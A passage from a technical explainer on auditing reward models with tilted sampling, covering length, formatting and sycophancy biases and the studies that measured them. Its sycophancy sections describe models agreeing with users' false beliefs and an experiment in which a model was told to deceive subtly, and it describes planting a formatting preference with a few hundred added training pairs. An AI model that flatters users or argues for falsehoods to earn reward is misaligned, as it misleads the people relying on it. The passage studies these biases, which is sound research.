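The larger problem is that successive responses share their openings. In a 200-token response, a rewrite starts within the first five tokens only about once in 40 steps. If those tokens determine whether the response agrees with the user, a chain of 1,000 steps proposes only about 25 rewrites that could change this, and it may reject many of them. The 1,000 responses in the pool then provide perhaps a dozen independent observations of agreement.

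Overall acceptance can still be 50%, because the chain keeps accepting new endings. The auditor would see many different texts and a very stable agreement rate. To detect the problem, the auditor can run several chains from different starting points, for example half from a response that agrees with the user and half from one that corrects the user. If the two groups still have different agreement rates at the end, the chains have not mixed. A chain's effective sample size also differs between traits, since a closing offer of help can change much more often than the opening sentence.

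### Sequential Monte Carlo

Another way to reach rare responses is sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial responses in parallel and periodically deletes unpromising ones and copies others. Since the reward model is only meant to score complete responses, the method needs a look-ahead function that estimates how well each partial response will turn out.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) introduced learned look-ahead functions, or "twists", to this kind of sampling from language models. A twist's ideal value for a partial response is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible completions. Suppose both corrections in the four-response example begin with "Actually", and the agreement and the odd praise begin with "You're". At β = 1, the ideal value is 4.05 for "Actually" and 6.15 for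 "You're". Multiplying these by the base model's probabilities of 70% and 30%, and rescaling, gives "You're" a probability of 39%, which is the combined share of agreement and praise under the tilt.

Ideal values would allow exact sampling from the tilted distribution, one token at a time, but in practice a network has to learn the values from examples. When the base model proposes the tokens, each partial response gets a weight equal to its new value divided by its previous value, and the copying step favours high-weight responses. At the end, the actual exp(r/β) replaces the look-ahead value, so the final weights can correct earlier errors if enough suitable responses have survived.

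Zhao and colleagues tested this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They wanted stories to which a classifier assigned a more than 99% probability of being toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and importance sampling from the base model generally found no such story. Sequential Monte Carlo with learned look-ahead eventually sampled the target almost exactly. Using the look-ahead function to guide the choice of each token cut the number of samples needed by orders of magnitude.

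They also devised a way to check the sampler's output. Sequential Monte Carlo provides a lower bound on log Z, and a single exact sample from the target makes it possible to compute an upper bound too. A small gap between the bounds guarantees that the sampler's output is close to the target. However, an exact sample is hard to obtain when the tilt is strong.

Copying can also make the final responses too similar. If one partial response seems much better than the rest, all the final responses may descend from it and share its opening. An auditor should count how many different early texts the final responses come from. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) adds accept-or-reject rewriting steps, similar in principle to QAlign's, to restore the lost diversity.

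### Preferences of the look-ahead function

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* how small look-ahead errors can accumulate when a sampler chooses each token by its estimated value and never corrects the choice. In their example, the base model writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and the reward only excludes strings that contain *c*, so the correct tilted distribution uses *a* and *b* equally often. If the look-ahead function overvalues every partial string ending in *a* by 10%, the sampler chooses *a* 52.4% of the time, and a string of 1,000 letters has about 524 *a*'s on average instead of 500. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the reward favors *a* over *b*.

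Errors can also hide a real preference. In another of their examples, the reward counts the ones in a string of zeros and ones, and the correct tilt makes 73% of the digits ones. If the look-ahead values arrive one step late, they are the same for both possible next digits, so the sampler produces ones 50% of the time, as the base model does.

Their remedy is to let the sampler backtrack. At each step it adds a token, deletes the last one or stays where it is. The sampler is more likely to enter an overvalued partial text but also more likely to back out of it, and these effects cancel. If the sampler uses the true weight for complete responses and the look-ahead errors stay within a constant factor, its complete responses converge to the tilted distribution. However, the running time can grow with the cube of the response length.

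Rohatgi and colleagues also had a small Qwen model write test cases for Python functions. They compared the lengths of the correct test cases with those in the target distribution. The error was 92.2 for the token-by-token sampler and 69.8 with backtracking. They hypothesize that some lengths are harder to generate than others, which biases the simpler sampler. An auditor studying length would have to rule out this kind of error before attributing a length preference to the reward model.

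*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for standard sequential Monte Carlo, a number of parallel responses proportional to the square of the response length is enough if the look-ahead errors are moderate and no single step changes the probabilities too much. Even with a perfect look-ahead function, the number must grow at least as fast as the square root of the length. In a controlled test with a known target distribution, better look-ahead values led to smaller sampling errors.

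On mathematics problems, however, the share of correct answers was often higher when the look-ahead values were less accurate. Golowich and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. A sampler can evidently be good at solving problems without following the tilted distribution, so an auditor can't choose a sampler by its benchmark results.

Importance sampling tests the samplers more directly. At a mild tilt, where the effective sample size is high, a weighted pool should give reliable trait frequencies, and QAlign or sequential Monte Carlo should reproduce them. A mismatch probably means the sampler has an error. A sampler that passes this test may still fail at a stronger tilt, where chains can get stuck more easily and look-ahead values are harder to learn. Running both samplers helps in that case, because a chain that is slow to change its openings and a biased look-ahead function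 are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer.

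## Length and formatting

Length is the easiest trait to measure in tilted samples. If the tilt makes responses longer on average, longer responses tend to have larger weights. The reward model may still not reward length itself, because longer responses may score higher by being better.

### Longer because better

Suppose half of a base model's responses to a prompt have 300 tokens and half have 100. Good responses make up 60% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones. One reward model gives every good response 2 points and every poor one 0, whatever its length. A second reward model gives the same scores but adds 0.5 points to long responses. Best-of-4 breaks ties at random.

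| | Base model | Best-of-4, indifferent to length | Best-of-4, bonus for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and long | 30% | 65.3% | 76.0% |
| Good and short | 10% | 21.8% | 11.1% |
| Poor and long | 20% | 4.3% | 10.4% |
| Poor and short | 40% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| Average length (tokens) | 200 | 239 | 273 |
| Long share of good responses | 75% | 75% | 87.3% |
| Long share of poor responses | 33.3% | 33.3% | 80.2% |

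With the first reward model, the average response grows by 39 tokens, and the correlation between length and reward is 0.41. Yet the reward does not depend on length among good responses or among poor ones. Responses grow longer because best-of-4 raises the share of good responses from 40% to 87%, and this base model's good responses are usually long. An exponential tilt at β = 1 similarly raises the share of long responses from 50% to 68%.

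The last two rows show how the reward models differ. Selecting with the first leaves the proportion of long responses unchanged at each quality level, while selecting with the second increases it at both levels.

This distinction matters for deciding whether the reward model needs fixing, but not for predicting whether training will lengthen responses, because both reward models lengthen them.

### Separating length from quality

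The first precaution is to compare responses to the same prompt, because a correlation pooled over prompts can be irrelevant to selection. *Reward Bias Substitution* examined a correction that can bring the pooled correlation close to zero, and found that the correlation within prompts changed sign for three of four recent reward models. But the correlation of 0.41 in the example comes from a single prompt, so this precaution isn't enough.

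One can also match responses on quality, as in the last two rows of the table. This is easiest for mathematics and code, where a program can check correctness, though a longer correct solution may still be better explained than a shorter one. For other prompts, someone has to grade the responses. A grader who favors length will overrate padded responses and match them with short ones that are actually better, which hides the same bias in the reward model.

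Another option is to look for pairs in which length and quality conflict. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds such a test from human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. It keeps pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown (the markup for bold type, lists and headings). Because some votes are careless, a reward model's errors on these pairs are hard to interpret alone, and are more informative when compared with its errors on pairs where the longer answer won.

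The most direct test is to change a response's length and keep its content. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generate response pairs designed to separate content quality from verbosity. Such edits never isolate length perfectly, because shortening a response can remove a useful caveat and padding it can make it harder to read. Like any pairwise test, they also can't predict the effect of selecting responses by reward.

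### An early study of length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of the improvement from RLHF was really an increase in length. They used Llama 7B models and three sets of comparisons:

- WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the StackExchange websites, ranked by upvotes.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies. A language model wrote both replies in each pair, with instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs" for the worse one.

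For each dataset, they trained a reward model and then used PPO to train an instruction-tuned model against it. The table shows win rates against the instruction-tuned model before PPO, with OpenAI models simulating the annotators.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length and reward within a prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
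| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate, PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of 8 responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The correlations between length and reward come from groups of eight responses to the same prompt, so they are close to what an auditor would see in a best-of-8 experiment. They are much stronger than one would expect from the data's slight lean toward longer responses, and the strongest is for WebGPT, where that lean is weakest. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had trouble learning from most of the pairs. Where a reward model was confident, it usually favoured the longer response, even when the shorter one was labelled as better.

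The paper measures the gain at equal length by sorting responses into bins 20 tokens wide and averaging the rise in reward within each bin. On WebGPT this left 2% of the gain, so the shift towards longer responses accounted for the other 98%. The paper's summary gives 70–90% for WebGPT and RLCD, which is too low for WebGPT. However, few WebGPT responses from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15.1% of the gain remained at equal length. On Stack, the responses were already near the length limit, so they had less room to grow.

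This method holds length constant but not quality, so it attributes to length any improvement that needs more words. For the first reward model in the earlier example, it would attribute 13% of the gain to length, although length has no direct effect on that model's scores. A link between length and quality as moderate as the one in that example would therefore not explain a figure of 98%.

The length-only reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L was a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Training on it did about as well as training on the learned reward models. Choosing the longest of eight responses (best-of-8 with length as the reward) did not do nearly as well on WebGPT or RLCD. On WebGPT, those responses averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training on length must therefore have changed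 something else that the simulated annotators preferred, besides the length of the answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding and led the model to write more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the trained model's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

A win rate of 58% is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned anything beyond length. Selecting responses by length alone is a useful baseline for an audit.

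Not every reward model in the study favoured long answers. Scores from one that Singhal and colleagues trained on harmlessness comparisons had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, perhaps because refusals are usually short and harmless.

### Recent reward models

Later work found that the direction of the bias can differ even among general-purpose reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five open reward models on grade-school mathematics problems. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184) and a wordier version of the correct one (477). A reward model unaffected by verbosity should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often with either version of the correct solution.

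All five reward models failed this test. The oldest, built from a DeBERTa network, could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones at ordinary lengths, but usually chose the correct solution when that solution was padded. Several of the newer models often preferred a concise wrong solution to a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. Some penalty for length may be fair, since 477 words is a lot for a school arithmetic problem, but padding a correct solution shouldn't make a reward model prefer a wrong one.

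*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) splits the pairs in RewardBench by whether the better response was longer or shorter. The reward model FsfairX was correct 95.1% of the time when the better response was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. Two other reward models had almost no gap. GRM, with 2 billion parameters, scored 89.9% and 89.3%, and INF, with 70 billion, scored 96.7% and 95.7%.

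These two reward models look much worse on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model favors correctness over style. In its easy pairs, the better response has the more attractive length and formatting, and in its hard pairs, the worse response does. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The Skywork figures come from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), and the others from Shinoda and colleagues.

| Reward model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
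|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.2, Gemma 2 27B | 88.9% | 42.1% |
| GRM, Gemma 2 2B | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| FsfairX, Llama 3 8B | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| INF, Llama 3.1 70B | 92.8% | 52.4% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 54.8% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 70.1% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 86.5% |

The RewardBench split may have hidden the bias of GRM and INF, because its two groups contain different prompts and could differ in difficulty. Alternatively, formatting may affect these reward models' scores more than length does. The best Skywork V2 model has a much smaller gap than the older ones, so the problem is not inevitable. The V2 models share a training pipeline, so the difference between the two 8B versions probably comes from their parent models.

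Both tests use fixed pairs, and a reward model can do well on those and still select longer responses. Shinoda and colleagues had each of their three reward models pick the best and worst of five responses to about 60,000 prompts, then trained language models on the chosen pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers became 11% longer with GRM, 12% with INF and 20% with FsfairX. Gemma 2 9B's answers became 18%, 27% and 28% longer, in the same order.

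The answers also got better by one measure, AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo compares answers. Llama's length-adjusted win rate rose from 26% to 38–41%. We therefore can't say how much of the added length came from the reward model favoring length itself and how much came with better content. Separating the two would require grading the selected responses and comparing lengths at equal quality.

### Bold type, lists and emojis

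In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied six other features that reward models might favour: bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure, here are…". For each feature, they collected 200 responses that contained it and paired each with a copy that differed only in having the feature removed. The table shows how often three open reward models preferred the version with the feature.

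| Reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |

With 200 pairs, results between about 43% and 57% could be due to chance. All three reward models favour bold type, but they differ on most of the other features, and FsfairX clearly scores answers with emojis lower. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to reduce several biases, favours lists more strongly than FsfairX does. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, favoured all six features. In one case it ranked a plain answer below a better one, then reversed the ranking when bold type was added to the plain answer.

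These percentages measure how consistently a feature raises the score, not by how much. A reward model that added 0.01 points for bold type would score the bold version higher every time if nothing else differed, but the bonus would rarely change which of several different responses scores highest.

### Injecting a preference for formatting

Zhang and colleagues then tested how little data it takes to create such a preference. They started from comparisons based on UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated by GPT-4, and removed every example with bold type or lists. A reward model trained on the rest preferred bold type in 57.5% of edited pairs and lists in 51%. Next they added pairs of the same response with and without the format, and labelled the formatted version as better.

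| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold after adding bold pairs | Preference for lists after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The original dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14% is at most about 100. Such pairs are unusually effective because their two responses differ only in format, so a reward model can fit the label only by rewarding the format. In an ordinary pair, many other differences could explain the rater's choice.

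### Formatting under best-of-n

To see how these preferences affect selection, Zhang and colleagues used an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B as the base model and drew up to 256 responses per prompt. The reward model with the clearest effect was trained on both kinds of added pairs, 0.7% with bold type and 1.4% with lists. In edited pairs, it preferred bold type 83% of the time and lists 80% of the time.

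| | Base model | Best-of-256 | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with bold type | 42.8% | 51.9% | × 1.44 |
| Responses with lists | 57.1% | 64.4% | × 1.36 |

These are modest changes for such a large n. If the bonus for bold type outweighed everything else, best-of-256 would return a response with bold type whenever the batch contained one. Other qualities probably decided many of the choices. The base model may also use bold type nearly always or almost never on many prompts, which leaves selection little room to change the rate. Figures for each prompt would show which explanation matters more.

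Both formats became more common with all four reward models in the experiment, including the one trained without any added pairs. In edited pairs, lists barely changed that reward model's scores, so it may resemble the first reward model in the length example. Lists could have become more common because they tend to appear in responses that it scores highly for other reasons.

### Formatting under repeated training

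Training can amplify a format much further. For these experiments, Zhang and colleagues started from a different Llama 3 8B model, which had been fine-tuned only on demonstrations and almost never used bold type. They trained it against the same reward model in several ways. Offline DPO used 60,000 prompts at once, with five responses to each from the starting model. Iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds and drew new responses from the updated model in each round.

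| Model | Bold type | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

Bold type has a base rate of 0.37%, so at most 1.8% of batches of five contain any, and the first round provides few examples to learn from. If the rate increases, more of the next round's batches will contain bold type, and the reward model can favour it again.

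An auditor would therefore have seen almost no sign of this growth in best-of-5 samples from the starting model. To detect the preference, the auditor would have had to prompt the base model for a balanced sample.

This kind of growth does not depend on deliberately biased data either. Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier project ran iterative DPO from the same starting model, using a reward model trained on a larger collection of preference data. The resulting model used bold type in 41.5% of its responses.

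## Sycophancy

Sycophancy is harder to measure than response length because someone has to decide what the user believes and whether the response should have gone along with it. Researchers have made these decisions differently, which is one reason they disagree about how reward models affect sycophancy.

### The Claude 2 reward model

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, carried out an early and detailed test using best-of-n. Most of them worked at Anthropic and had access to the reward model behind its chatbot Claude 2. They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

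- Feedback sycophancy: the user asks for comments on an argument and says that they like it or dislike it. GPT-4 judges whether the comments are more positive than those given to a neutral request. The measure is how much more often this happens when the user likes the argument.
- Answer sycophancy: the user asks a factual question and adds a tentative opinion, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. The measure is the change in accuracy compared with the plain question.
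- Mimicry sycophancy: the user asks for an analysis of a famous poem but names the wrong poet. The measure is how often the response repeats the wrong name without giving the right one.

For each prompt, the researchers drew 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3 that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to be harmless. The Claude 2 reward model then picked the best of n responses for n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. This reward model had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.

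They also built a comparison scorer from the same reward model by adding an exchange to the start of each conversation in which the user asks for an honest and accurate response that ignores the user's own opinions or mistakes, and the assistant agrees. They used it to choose from the same 32 responses.

The Claude 2 reward model consistently selected more sycophantic responses than the comparison scorer, but answer and mimicry sycophancy still fell below their starting levels as n increased. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) say in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* that feedback sycophancy rose in this experiment.

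Sharma and colleagues also tracked the three measures during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2 and of an older 52-billion-parameter model, which Anthropic had trained against a different reward model.

| | Best-of-n, Claude 2 reward model | Reinforcement learning, Claude 2 | Reinforcement learning, older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback sycophancy | rose | rose | rose |
| Answer sycophancy | fell | no rise reported | rose |
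| Mimicry sycophancy | fell | rose | no clear trend |

### What each comparison can show

The comparison with n = 1 shows how selection changes the base model's behaviour. Since mimicry fell, responses that repeated the wrong poet's name must have been less common among the highest-scoring ones. The reward model may not penalise the mistake itself, because responses that name the right poet may also contain better analysis, just as longer responses can score higher because they are better.

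The gap between the ordinary reward model and the comparison scorer shows how much sycophancy a better choice from the same responses would have avoided, but not whether the reward model favours sycophancy overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the base model's responses repeat the mistake, and that selection lowers this to 45% with the ordinary reward model and 20% with the comparison scorer. The ordinary reward model makes sycophancy less common, but a better choice would have lowered it by another 25 percentage points.

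It does support Sharma and colleagues' more modest conclusion that the reward model sometimes prefers a sycophantic response to a truthful one. Both scorers are the same network, so the network can evidently detect some of the sycophancy when the conversation includes a request for honesty. Without that request, other qualities of the response can outweigh the sycophancy.

The reinforcement learning results are the closest to what a developer wants to predict, but more factors affect them. The starting model and prompts were different, and training may have moved the model further from its starting point than best-of-32 does, where the KL divergence is at most 2.5 nats. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning would have removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly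 discouraged it, but the sycophancy remained.

An auditor who looked only at the best-of-n samples would have expected mimicry to fall, but it rose when Anthropic trained Claude 2 against the same reward model. Sharma and colleagues leave the interaction between reward model and optimisation method to later work.

### Convincing falsehoods

Natural samples may contain few really persuasive sycophantic responses, so Sharma and colleagues also constructed some. They collected 266 misconceptions from a test called TruthfulQA, a podcast about health myths, and GPT-4. In each prompt, the user states a misconception and asks for a comment. They compared three kinds of response:

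- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right."
- a full correction, which explains why the user is wrong
- a sycophantic response, which argues persuasively for the misconception

The helpful-only Claude wrote the last two kinds. For the sycophantic ones, the researchers told it to deceive people subtly, drew 4,096 responses and kept the one that scored highest with the reward model used to train the helpful-only Claude.

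The Claude 2 reward model scored the sycophantic response above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the full correction above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest eighth of the misconceptions it scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time.

The 95% result is weak evidence that the reward model rewards sycophancy, because a persuasive paragraph was compared with a single dismissive sentence. A reward model that gives higher scores to detailed responses could produce the same result. Comparing the sycophantic responses with the full corrections is fairer. The corrections were still at a disadvantage if, as the description suggests, only the sycophantic responses were selected by best-of-4096 sampling, since the Claude 2 reward model may share some preferences with the reward model used to select them.

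Results on the hardest items also need careful interpretation. Sharma and colleagues ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave to each misconception being true, which was below 5% for 84% of the items. The hardest group therefore contains the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. If the reward model made the same mistakes, it could score a false argument highly without any preference for pleasing the user. The researchers warn that some of their "misconceptions" may be true, and their ranking would tend to put those in the hardest group. That group includes the claim that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking, which is at least debatable.

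Human raters had similar trouble. Five crowdworkers, who were not allowed to check facts, compared the full correction with the sycophantic response for each misconception. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably on the more difficult misconceptions. More labels from non-experts under the same conditions might therefore do little to fix the reward model.

### Selecting from a deceptive model

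In the last part of this test, the researchers kept the instruction to deceive and drew 4,096 responses to each misconception. Selecting among them with the Claude 2 reward model made the responses more truthful on average, but less so than selecting with a comparison scorer that had a similar request for accuracy. On the hardest items, about 75% of the responses the reward model selected were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer, which picks a truthful response whenever there is one.

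Even the ideal scorer could not select a truthful response for about a quarter of the hardest items, because none of the 4,096 responses refuted the misconception. The other three-quarters had at least one truthful response, and the Claude 2 reward model selected one for about a third of these items.

This is a demanding test, because truthful responses may have been very rare. Suppose only one response in 1,000 is truthful, and scores are normally distributed with the same spread for truthful and deceptive responses. If truthful responses score half a standard deviation higher on average, best-of-4096 returns one only about 0.5% of the time. Although this reward model favours truthful responses and selection makes them about five times as common, nearly every selected response is still deceptive. The 75% figure measures how well the reward model can correct a deceptive base model and is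 weak evidence of what it would do to an ordinary one.

### Agreement against correction

Shapira and colleagues used a balanced sample of agreeing and correcting responses. They took factual questions from the test sets that Sharma and colleagues had released and added pressure from the user in two ways. The user either suggests an answer but says they're not sure, or replies to the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

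For each prompt, 64 responses were generated under an instruction to support the user's position and 64 under an instruction to be accurate and correct mistakes. Three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

The agreeing responses had a higher average reward than the correcting ones on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones had no clear advantage, and it was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The 30–40% figure includes these prompts however small the difference in reward, so it isn't a rate of sycophantic responses.

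Shapira and colleagues point out a confound in this design. The instruction to support the user may produce more encouraging or less hedged text, and a reward model may score that style higher in itself. They did not control for length or for the strength of positive language.

They then tested whether the gap predicts how best-of-n affects sycophancy. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and drew ordinary responses from a different base model, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. As n increased, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

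The covariance result makes such a link likely but doesn't guarantee that a gap measured on one model's instructed responses will hold for another model's natural ones. The successful prediction supports using balanced samples in audits. The overall change still depends on both groups of prompts, because a rise on 35% of them could be smaller than the fall on the rest.

Shapira and colleagues also found that a version of the Llama model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the starting model. This version was a ready-made checkpoint that may have been trained with a different reward model, so the result doesn't directly confirm predictions based on the three reward models they scored.

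### How raters' bias enters the reward

The second part of their theory asks which preferences among raters would give agreement a higher average reward. Take a prompt where the user is wrong, and let P(a, c) be the probability that a rater prefers an agreeing response a to a correcting response c. Their measure of bias is

B = average of log[P(a, c) / (1 − P(a, c))]

where a and c are independent draws from the base model's agreeing and correcting responses. B is positive if, on average, the log-odds favour agreement.

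If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule exactly, the log-odds for a pair equal r(a) − r(c). The average over all pairs is the mean reward of agreeing responses minus the mean reward of correcting ones, so B equals the mean gap. By Theorem 4, B and the mean gap always have the same sign, even under other rules, as long as the reward model uses the same rule as the raters.

B can be negative even if raters choose agreement more often than not. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat any correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54.1% of comparisons. But the log-odds are 0.405 for the first group and −4.595 for the second, so B = 0.9 · 0.405 − 0.1 · 4.595 = −0.095.

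In this example, the reward model gives agreement a lower average score than correction, and a weak tilt makes agreement less common. But at any β below about 10.5, agreement is more common than in the base model. If half of the base model's responses agree with the user, 57.5% do at β = 1. This happens because the very bad responses soon become negligible as the tilt gets stronger, and the remaining agreeing responses score higher than the corrections.

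Real preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry rule exactly, and Theorem 5 allows for this. Let ε be the average error in the fitted model's probabilities for pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response. If the true and fitted probabilities for these pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ, then

mean gap ≥ B − ε / [δ · (1 − δ)]

With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the last term is 0.22. If some probabilities are as extreme as 2% or 98%, the term is 1.02, and only a strong bias among raters would guarantee a positive gap.

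Shapira and colleagues give an example where misfit reverses the sign. Of four responses, b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94.4% of the time, and c beats b 64.4% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, so giving each response a single score cannot represent them. B is 0.316 in favour of agreement, but the best Bradley-Terry fit gives agreement an average reward 0.066 lower.

Both theorems assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to assign any score to any response. Christian and colleagues found that real reward models also inherit preferences from their parent models. A positive gap in a real reward model therefore does not prove that its raters preferred agreement.

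Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favor responses that agree with a mistaken user. Agreement can seem kinder, even to a rater who knows that the user is wrong, or the rater may hold the same false belief. If the second reason is important, people who rate responses to their own prompts should introduce more bias than independent raters would, but this is a conjecture that Shapira and colleagues have not tested.

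### The smallest correction

A developer who can't remove the bias from the data can subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses. Theorem 6 gives the smallest penalty that stops the tilt from making agreement more common on a prompt where the user is wrong. With m1 and m0 again as the average weights of the agreeing responses and of the others, the penalty is

λ = β · log(m1 / m0)

if m1 is larger than m0, and zero otherwise. Subtracting λ from the reward divides the weight of every agreeing response by exp(λ/β), which equals m1/m0. The two average weights are then equal, so agreement keeps its base-model frequency.

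Among distributions no more agreeable than the base model, the corrected one has the smallest KL divergence from the original tilted distribution. It changes the total probability of each group but not the proportions within the groups.

The four responses to the user with a false belief show what this means in practice. If the odd praise counts as agreement, the correction at β = 0.5 is λ = 0.87:

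| Response | Base model | Tilted, β = 0.5 | Tilted with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short correction | 50.0% | 7.4% | 17.7% |
| Long correction | 20.0% | 21.7% | 52.3% |
| Agreement | 29.0% | 11.6% | 4.9% |
| Odd praise | 1.0% | 59.3% | 25.1% |
| Agreement and praise together | 30.0% | 70.9% | 30.0% |

The combined share returns to 30%, as the theorem guarantees, but the odd praise is still 25 times as common as in the base model. The correction controls how often responses count as agreement, but not how bad the agreement is. It also only prevents an increase, so it doesn't remove sycophancy already in the base model.

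The result depends heavily on the detector that labels responses as agreeing. If it failed to recognise the praise, agreement would appear to fall from 29.0% to 11.6%. The formula would then give a penalty of zero, and the praise would stay at 59.3%. Shapira and colleagues expect any real detector to be noisy, because users often imply their views and a response can agree through selective framing. Training against the detector could also teach a model to exploit the detector's mistakes.

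Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps agreement from rising on average over a set of prompts, because computing a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical. With the single penalty, responses to some prompts may become more sycophantic while responses to others become less so. The developer must also know on which prompts the user is wrong. They did not test either version experimentally.

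### A penalty from the reward model's activations

Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a similar penalty. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic responses from the reward model's internal activations. They used only about 400 training examples, a quarter of which were about movie reviews with a known right answer, so that the probe would learn not to treat agreement with a correct user as sycophancy.

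The new reward was the original reward minus λ times the probe's sycophancy score. They set λ so that, among responses to the same poem, the penalty varied about three-quarters as much as the original reward. This choice controls how much the penalty influences selection, but it isn't the smallest correction from Theorem 6.

The test measured feedback sycophancy on poems. The positivity gap is how often feedback became more positive when the user liked the poem, minus how often it did when the user disliked it. The gap is zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion and 100 points for one that always follows it. The base model was OpenChat-3.5, a fine-tuned chat model, and n went up to 32.

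On 300 poems, best-of-n sampling with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, widened the positivity gap as n increased, but narrowed it once the penalty was subtracted. Choosing from the same 32 responses could therefore increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the scorer.

The result doesn't show whether the feedback became more accurate. In the part of the probe's training data most like the test, the examples labelled not sycophantic were neutral comments. A penalty learned from this data could favour bland feedback, which would also reduce the positivity gap. Papadatos and Freedman left measuring any loss in other qualities to future work.

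They also tried Starling-RM, a smaller reward model trained only on AI-generated preferences. With this model, best-of-n clearly reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. They say this contradicts Sharma and colleagues. The difference could come from the reward model's training data or its size, though they note that the language model that generated those preferences tended to be sycophantic itself. Sharma and colleagues also found reductions on two of their three measures, so the disagreement is specifically about feedback sycophancy.

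Starling-RM also allows a rare comparison of selection with training from the same base model. Its developers had trained OpenChat-3.5 against it to produce the chatbot Starling-LM. Best-of-n had lowered sycophancy enough to suggest that training would greatly reduce it, but on 100 poems, Starling-LM was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5. An increase that small might be chance, but there was no sign of a large reduction.

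### Do people prefer agreement?

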